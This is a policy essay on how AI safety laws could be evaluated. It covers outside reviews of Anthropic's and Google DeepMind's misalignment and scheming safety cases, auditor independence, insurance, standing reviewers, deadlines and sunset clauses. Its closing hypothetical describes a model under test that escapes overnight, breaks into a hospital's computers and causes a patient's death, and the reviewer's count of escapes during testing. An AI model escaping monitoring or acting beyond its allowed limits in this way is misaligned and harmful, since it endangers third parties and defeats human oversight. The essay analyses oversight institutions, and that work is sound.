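The British government once planned to assess its approach to AI regulation as a whole. In March 2023 it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, and gave them five principles to apply, including safety and fairness. Because each regulator would see only part of the system, the government promised a central function that would gather data from regulators, companies and charities, assess how the system was working across the economy, and advise ministers on what to change.

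This would have been close to a standing reviewer of AI regulation, but not an independent one, because ministers planned to start it inside the government that had designed the policy. It would also have had difficulty assessing the five principles, because they had no legal force. If a hospital's AI system became safer, the reviewer could not easily have told whether the principles, existing medical law or the hospital's own caution had caused the improvement.

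In February 2024 the government said it would start discussions that spring with experts and others about its plan for assessing the system. It lost the general election in July. The new government had different priorities and promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The central function does not appear to have published an evaluation of the 2023 approach. Parliament had never created the function by law, so ministers could let it lapse without a vote.

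### Two outside reviews of safety claims

METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August 2026 report's argument about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). They broadly agreed that the risk was low, but thought the report's evidence fell well short of proving it.

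Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions. The veto was still a serious weakness, because a reviewer who knows a company can block publication may write more gently, and the public may never learn that a blocked review existed.

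Anthropic soon improved the terms. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic would have no veto over the METR staff's risk analysis.

In November METR published another review, this time with access to extensive private data: *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covered the danger that AI could automate much of AI research and speed up progress faster than people could manage. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but they thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of this danger.

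Readers could not check much of the evidence behind METR's November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. By then the reviewers had seen far more evidence than they had a few weeks earlier, in October, when they could publish everything they wrote but had seen little.

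METR did secure the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where they still have to trust METR.

A review can also change what a company publishes. In May, after reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. This makes the reviewer's influence unusually easy to trace, although improving a report doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

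The second outside review looked at a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model wasn't capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining that argument. They found important gaps in it and doubted one of its main assumptions.

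The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, they had to guess at some basic facts. The company hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, which included any single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few AI researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also weren't sure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

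Google DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing an argument that outsiders could criticise. The reviewers said its safety case was unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. If outside criticism falls mainly on the companies that disclose the most, others may decide it is safer to disclose less.

The companies arranged or allowed these reviews voluntarily, and the reviewers examined the companies' arguments, not a law. An assessor of SB 53 could still use them. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, before the act took effect, which provides a limited baseline for one company. If METR applied the same method to several developers every year, the results could show whether their safety arguments were getting better, but not how much of any improvement was due to SB 53.

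### Private regulators and certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to have private companies do some of the regulating. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer has to buy oversight from one of them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) presents this as a way to attract more investment and invention to the problem of how to regulate AI. A private regulator that found a cheaper or more reliable way to test models would win customers.

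But the government would have to know whether each private regulator was delivering the safety it had promised. If the required outcome were no more than one catastrophe a century among a regulator's clients, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to confirm that from the record alone. So even if the scheme produced better methods, officials would in practice have to judge the private regulators by their tests and inspections, much as they would judge a public one.

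Another of Hadfield's proposals would probably help an assessor of AI law more. In July 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model was, what data they had used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew about. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, which would give developers a strong reason to register. If the US government had created this register in 2023, an assessor of SB 53 could now compare developers' tests before and after the law.

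In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that they met a high standard of care. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's models couldn't sue that developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and defective products. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by lowering their standards.

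The protection from lawsuits would give developers a good reason to join. It would also prevent some of the lawsuits that reveal internal documents, but the certifier's files could partly replace that evidence if the government could read them. Because joining would be optional, an assessor could compare certified developers with uncertified ones, though careful companies would probably be the most willing to join.

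### California's certification law

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, but legislators dropped that part. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a certification scheme and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". No company has to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

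The wording explains why early descriptions of the law conflicted. SB 813 defines an ordinary AI audit as a check on whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. But to become an independent verification organisation, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The same firm could therefore do both kinds of work, and a reader of its report would need to check which kind it had done.

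Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to say what it found. Legislators could therefore learn from these reports how auditors test models, but not whether models in California were becoming safer. Each organisation could also report how many systems it had examined and how many problems it had found, which would take little extra work and wouldn't require it to name its clients.

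In July the bill would still have created a permanent AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act gave the commission's work to an existing agency. The commission would have dealt with standards and auditors, but as a permanent body with technical staff, it might later have reviewed the state's AI laws too.

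From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to check whether AI companies comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both of California's AI auditing laws because it feared the state would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. Illinois already requires audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's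 act also contains detailed rules on auditors' competence and on publishing their reports.

### Who hires the referee

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. An auditor known to be lenient could then win more business than a strict one. The same problem would arise under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. It would also arise under a Connecticut pilot scheme, where certification by one of up to five approved organisations would help a company in court.

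California and Illinois prohibit auditor fees that depend on the audit's result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from choosing a more lenient auditor next time.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with several hundred plants. At a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors at the remaining plants worked under the old system and often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, and the plants under it reduced their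 pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from removing the plant's control over payment. But the experiment measured pollution as well as paperwork, and it suggests a change to the Illinois law. Developers could pay into a fund, and the state could assign the auditors and pay them from it. A similar experiment with AI companies would tell us much less, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

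LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that missed a dangerous weakness might have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a financial reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless companies more.

Relying on insurers works best for moderate and fairly common losses, such as data breaches. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. They also limit how much they will pay, so an insurer that covered $1 billion of damage would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. When Congress wanted private nuclear power in 1957, it limited the industry's liability, partly because insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a major accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers are already asking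 governments for permission to exclude AI risks.

Insurance prices could still help someone assess a safety rule. If insurers charged less to developers that carried out six weeks of adversarial testing, the insurers would be betting their own money that the testing reduced claims. They could be wrong, and claims leave out harm that nobody sues over, but the discount would be better evidence that the testing works than a certificate confirming that it took place.

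### When governments should do the auditing

Governments can examine AI companies directly, which avoids the problem of private auditors who are friendly to the companies they audit. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, medical software, finance and telecommunications. They divided each audit into three stages (designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it) and looked at who carried out each one.

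Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could be badly hurt, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. In aviation, they were heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private firms collected and judged the evidence, and public officials only checked the firms. Frontier AI seems closer to aviation on all four points. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies themselves test models' most dangerous abilities, especially where this requires access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could review a company's management and security.

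By their own rough estimate, a public body might need hundreds of staff to do this in the US or the EU. They looked at how the nine regimes had matched auditors to risks, and assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risks. They say they didn't measure how effective the regimes were. So their comparison is a good guide to how governments have divided auditing work, but weaker evidence that the division prevents accidents.

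Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, but under much stricter conditions. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do this. They also want auditors to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, which goes further than California's ban on job-seeking during the audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they know the practical difficulties but could gain from more demand for audits.

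They recommend a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It would write auditing standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This "auditor of auditors" could discover that a firm had passed developers it should have failed. But even if every audit were accurate, the danger would remain if the law demanded too little of developers.

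### What a reviewer of AI law would need

None of these bodies has both the job of assessing a safety law and the evidence to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute can study a model closely, but it has no right to see the incident reports that companies send to New York or California. The city and state auditors who examine regulators can read official files but not a developer's test results. METR has had access to internal information at Anthropic, but it has no legal right to such access at Anthropic's competitors.

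A reviewer of AI law would need access to records from both the regulator and AI companies. To assess whether a duty to monitor models during testing had reduced escapes, for example, it would need the regulator's incident reports, each developer's own logs, the number of tests each developer had run, and similar records from before the duty began. The logs would show escapes that companies hadn't reported.

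The reviewer would also need the right to publish its conclusions without a company's permission. It could protect trade secrets as METR does, by leaving out sensitive details and telling readers which findings depend on them. It would need technical staff, though probably far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues estimate, because it could reuse the work of auditors and government testers instead of examining every model itself. As reviewers in other fields have found, it would also need secure funding, members whom ministers can't easily remove, and a government that has to respond to its recommendations.

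Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the UK's House of Lords, has proposed a body that would do part of this. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, would create an AI Authority with a legal duty to monitor and evaluate how well the country's whole framework for regulating AI works. The bill would write the white paper's promise into law, so a minister couldn't simply drop it.

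But the AI Authority would also coordinate regulators, look for gaps in their responsibilities and accredit AI auditors. If accredited auditors kept missing dangerous models, the authority would have to report a failure that was partly its own. Parliament could avoid this by giving the evaluation to a separate office. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election later that month. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it hasn't become law.

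## Dividing the work between courts, regulators and reviewers

If one institution does a job badly, another might do it worse. Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argued that all institutions are seriously imperfect, so anyone choosing between them should look for the "best, or least imperfect" one (*In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, 1981). He complained that economists who studied law often found fault with markets without asking whether courts or legislatures would do better. Similarly, showing that AI regulators judge their own rules leniently doesn't justify using courts unless judges would do better with the cases and evidence they actually get.

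Shaffer (2017) explains in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* that Komesar's method focuses on who takes part in a decision, because that biases every institution. Suppose a testing rule costs eight developers $50 million each and saves 40 million residents an average of $25. The residents gain $1 billion in total and the developers lose only $400 million. But each developer can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while no resident would sue over $25. Developers will therefore be overrepresented in court, in a regulator's consultations and in the legislature.

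The method alone can't determine which institution is best. *The Limits of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, a commentary on applying it to investment law, likens it to a hospital checklist, which helps prevent mistakes but can't guarantee a good decision. Komesar also took the goal as given, but the goal matters a great deal here because the best institution for checking compliance may be a poor one for judging effectiveness.

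### The case for each assessor

Courts are independent and can compel disclosure. A federal judge keeps her job whatever she decides about a rule, and an injured person can sue without the government's permission. California withholds companies' incident reports from the public (CalMatters, 2025), but someone who sues a developer can demand its records.

The best objection to relying on courts is that even a judge who saw every document would usually be deciding whether one company was careless or one official acted unlawfully, not whether the regulation works. She would also see only the disputes that somebody could afford to bring.

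Regulators have more knowledge and can act faster. They can question every company the day after an incident, and some can change their own rules in response. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, lets the state's new AI office require developers to give more information after an incident.

But most of a regulator's knowledge comes from the companies. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that companies always know more than their overseers, and that AI developers are still learning what their own systems can do. A regulator can also agree to receive less information. Every three months, large developers must send New York's office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, unless the office accepts another schedule. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements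 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT advises developers to consider asking for a less frequent schedule. A regulator would also have a stake in finding that its rules worked, even if it were perfectly informed.

A standing review body has no such stake if it neither wrote nor enforces the rules, and its job is to examine the whole law.

Another body would not cost very much. Twenty staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year. By comparison, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A shortage of experts is a bigger problem. Howell notes that developers and regulators already compete for the same people, so some of the reviewer's 20 staff would otherwise be supervising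 companies.

Someone also has to check the reviewer, which may be careless or too friendly with the industry. Periodic outside review would be cheaper than a second permanent reviewer, which would itself need checking. Public auditors in the US already work this way, since government auditing standards require every audit organisation to have an outside peer review at least once every three years. A reviewer's mistakes should also do less damage than a regulator's or a judge's, because a reviewer can't order anyone to do anything.

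A standing reviewer seems the least imperfect choice for judging effectiveness, mainly because legislators can fix its worst weaknesses by giving it access to records and requiring the government to respond to it. A regulator has a stake in the success of its own rules, and legislators can't remove that.

### Deadlines that a court can enforce

*Norton* confirmed that a judge can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. Completing a review by a fixed date is such a step. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue if the EPA misses one of its five-yearly reviews of air-pollution limits. By 1994 the review of the limits on particles was two years late. The American Lung Association sued, and a federal judge in Arizona ordered the agency to finish. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which penetrate deep into the lungs.

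In the EU, national governments and other EU institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for Sweden and rejected the Commission's argument that it had to finish an impact assessment first. Even then, the Commission didn't adopt the criteria until 2017. A government could probably bring a similar case if the Commission missed one of the review dates in Article 112 of the AI Act.

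Outsiders need to be able to see that a deadline has passed, and California has an online register for this purpose. Its entry for the yearly incident report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists each due date, starting on 1 January 2027, and has a column for the date the Office of Emergency Services files the report.

A judge can order an agency to deliver a late report but can't ensure that the report is good. Legislators can help by listing the questions it must cover, such as how many tests companies ran and what evidence there is about what would have happened without the rule. If the agency skipped a question, a court could order it to answer.

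### A duty to respond

Under a duty to respond, the government must publicly accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and give its reasons. A reviewer can then show Parliament or the press where the government disagreed. In some legal systems, a court could also examine whether the reasons for rejecting a recommendation were rational.

If an inquest in England and Wales reveals a danger that could kill other people, the coroner must write to whoever could reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing, but the law sets no penalty for failing to reply. In 2022 a coroner investigated the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online. He wrote to the government and to companies including Meta and Pinterest, so one inquest raised questions for the wider industry.

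The deadline for replying to a reviewer should suit the subject under review. Ministers have 12 months to answer the Office for Environmental Protection's progress reports, but by then an AI company may have replaced the model that caused the problem. New York's AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders any recommended changes to the RAISE Act every year from 2028, but the New York State Senate's text doesn't require any of them to reply.

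### Expiry dates

If legislators do nothing, a rule with a review date stays in force, while a rule with an expiry date (a sunset clause) ends. An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, but the rule's supporters lose if the evidence is unclear and legislators can't agree.

Most major provisions of the Great American AI Act would expire, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the duties to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor would end after three years. Auditors would report twice a year on whether each framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so Congress could have up to six rounds of reports before deciding whether to renew the duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists a Government Accountability Office report on federal laws that hold back AI innovation, but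 no study of whether the duties themselves had reduced risk.

The draft bill also puts the duty to report incidents in the same section as the framework duty. Both would therefore end on the same day, and nobody could easily tell whether incidents rose once companies no longer had to follow their frameworks. Congress could avoid this by keeping the reporting duty in force for several more years.

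The US ban on assault weapons shows that a law with a time limit can expire while the evidence about its effects is still weak. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In a 2004 study for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper judged that the ban's effects on gun violence would probably be small at best if Congress renewed it. He thought it was too early for a definite answer, partly because millions of older high-capacity magazines were still legal. Congress let the ban expire that September.

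Renewal can also become routine. Britain passed a "temporary" terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001.

### Sharing evidence

A reviewer's report can save a court a lot of work. US federal courts can usually admit the findings of an official investigation in civil cases. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), about a fatal Navy training flight, the Supreme Court held that these findings can include an investigator's opinions about the cause.

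Congress has barred people from using accident reports by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, in lawsuits for damages, although factual reports by the board's investigators are admissible. This helps keep the board out of disputes about who should pay, and witnesses may speak more freely. The same rule could apply in damages suits to a body that reviews AI regulation. If someone challenged the regulator in court, though, the judge should be able to read the review body's conclusions as well as its factual findings, because those conclusions would concern the regulator's work.

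Reviewers can also get evidence from lawsuits. After families' lawyers found the General Motors ignition defect before the regulator, NHTSA, did, the agency published guidance in 2016 recommending that confidentiality orders and settlements in car-safety cases let the parties give it safety information. A law on AI could make such terms compulsory and let the parties share the information with the reviewer too, who would have to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies might then fight harder over which documents they have to produce, but a settlement would no longer stop the regulator and the reviewer from seeing those already produced.

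### Choosing and paying the reviewer

New York requires large frontier developers to share the cost of its AI office. A similar levy could pay for a reviewer. A levy of $6 million divided among eight developers comes to $750,000 each, at most 0.15% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Legislators should fix the amount in law and send it directly to the reviewer, because a regulator that controlled the money could punish criticism.

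The head of the Government Accountability Office has unusually strong protection. The president chooses a candidate, usually from a list drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate must approve the choice. The appointment lasts 15 years and can't be renewed, and only Congress can remove the holder. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A federal AI reviewer with the same protection could therefore investigate and report, but not enforce the rules.

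### An incident at a company that kept its promises

In March 2028, a Californian developer leaves a model running overnight to test its hacking ability. The company has promised in its safety framework that staff will look at any alarm within 12 hours. At midnight the model escapes and triggers an alarm. The model breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts some of them down, and a patient dies. At nine in the morning, three hours before the deadline, an employee sees the alarm and stops the model.

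Suppose that California has by then created a reviewer with access to company records, and that the governor must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The other institutions have their current powers. The times are estimates, except for the reporting and response deadlines.

| Time after the death | Who acts | What they could find | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The company's account of what happened | Nothing |
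| 6 months | Attorney General | The company followed its framework | Nothing under SB 53 |
| 9 months | Reviewer | Twelve hours is too slow | Nothing directly |
| 12 months | Governor | Whether the reviewer's advice is sound | Can propose a bill |
| 22 months | Legislature | Whether a minimum standard is worth its cost | The rule for every developer |
| 3 years or more | Jury | Whether the company was careless | What one company pays |

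The company must report the death, because SB 53 covers any loss of control of a frontier model that kills someone. But the report need include little more than the date, a "short and plain statement", and why the incident qualifies. California law already lets the Office of Emergency Services pass such reports to "appropriate state agencies", so a reviewer within the state government could receive this one without a change in the law.

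The Attorney General can't seek a penalty for breaking the framework, since the company obeyed it. He might still sue under older laws, as he did over the break-in at Hugging Face.

The reviewer asks all eight large developers for their records and finds 40 escapes during tests over two years. The model reached someone else's computer in 9 of 24 escapes at companies that promised to check alarms within 12 hours, and in 2 of 16 at companies that promised to check within one hour. The difference is suggestive, but chance alone would produce one at least this large in the same direction about one time in twelve. The reviewer therefore has engineers replay the March escape on a sealed copy of the hospital's network. When they stop the model after an hour, it never reaches the hospital's computers.

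This shows that a faster response would probably have prevented the death, but not whether SB 53 helped or hurt. To assess the law's effect, the reviewer compares the company's older frameworks with its current one. If the company promised a check within one hour in 2025, then extended this to 12 hours after SB 53 made its promises enforceable, the law may have made the company less careful.

The developer could adopt a one-hour limit immediately, but it could lengthen the limit later, and its competitors wouldn't have to adopt one. The Department of Technology's yearly review wouldn't help, because it covers only the law's definitions, not response times.

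Only the Legislature could set a minimum for every developer in the state. If the reviewer reported in December 2028 and legislators passed a bill the following September, the law would normally take effect on 1 January 2030. They could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote.

Congress might take that choice away from California. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, developed from the Great American AI Act, would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate, according to the legislation-tracking website BillTrack50. One of these organisations might have objected to the 12-hour limit before anyone died. If nobody did, Congress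 might have to set the new minimum.

Meanwhile, the patient's family sues the developer for negligence. Obeying SB 53 doesn't protect the developer, because the act leaves people's other legal rights intact. During discovery, the family's lawyers find emails in which a manager rejected a night shift that would have cost $2 million a year. If the family settles in 2030, no jury will decide whether rejecting the shift was careless. But under a rule for sharing court evidence, the reviewer would already have the emails and could ask the other seven developers whether anyone watches their alarms at night.
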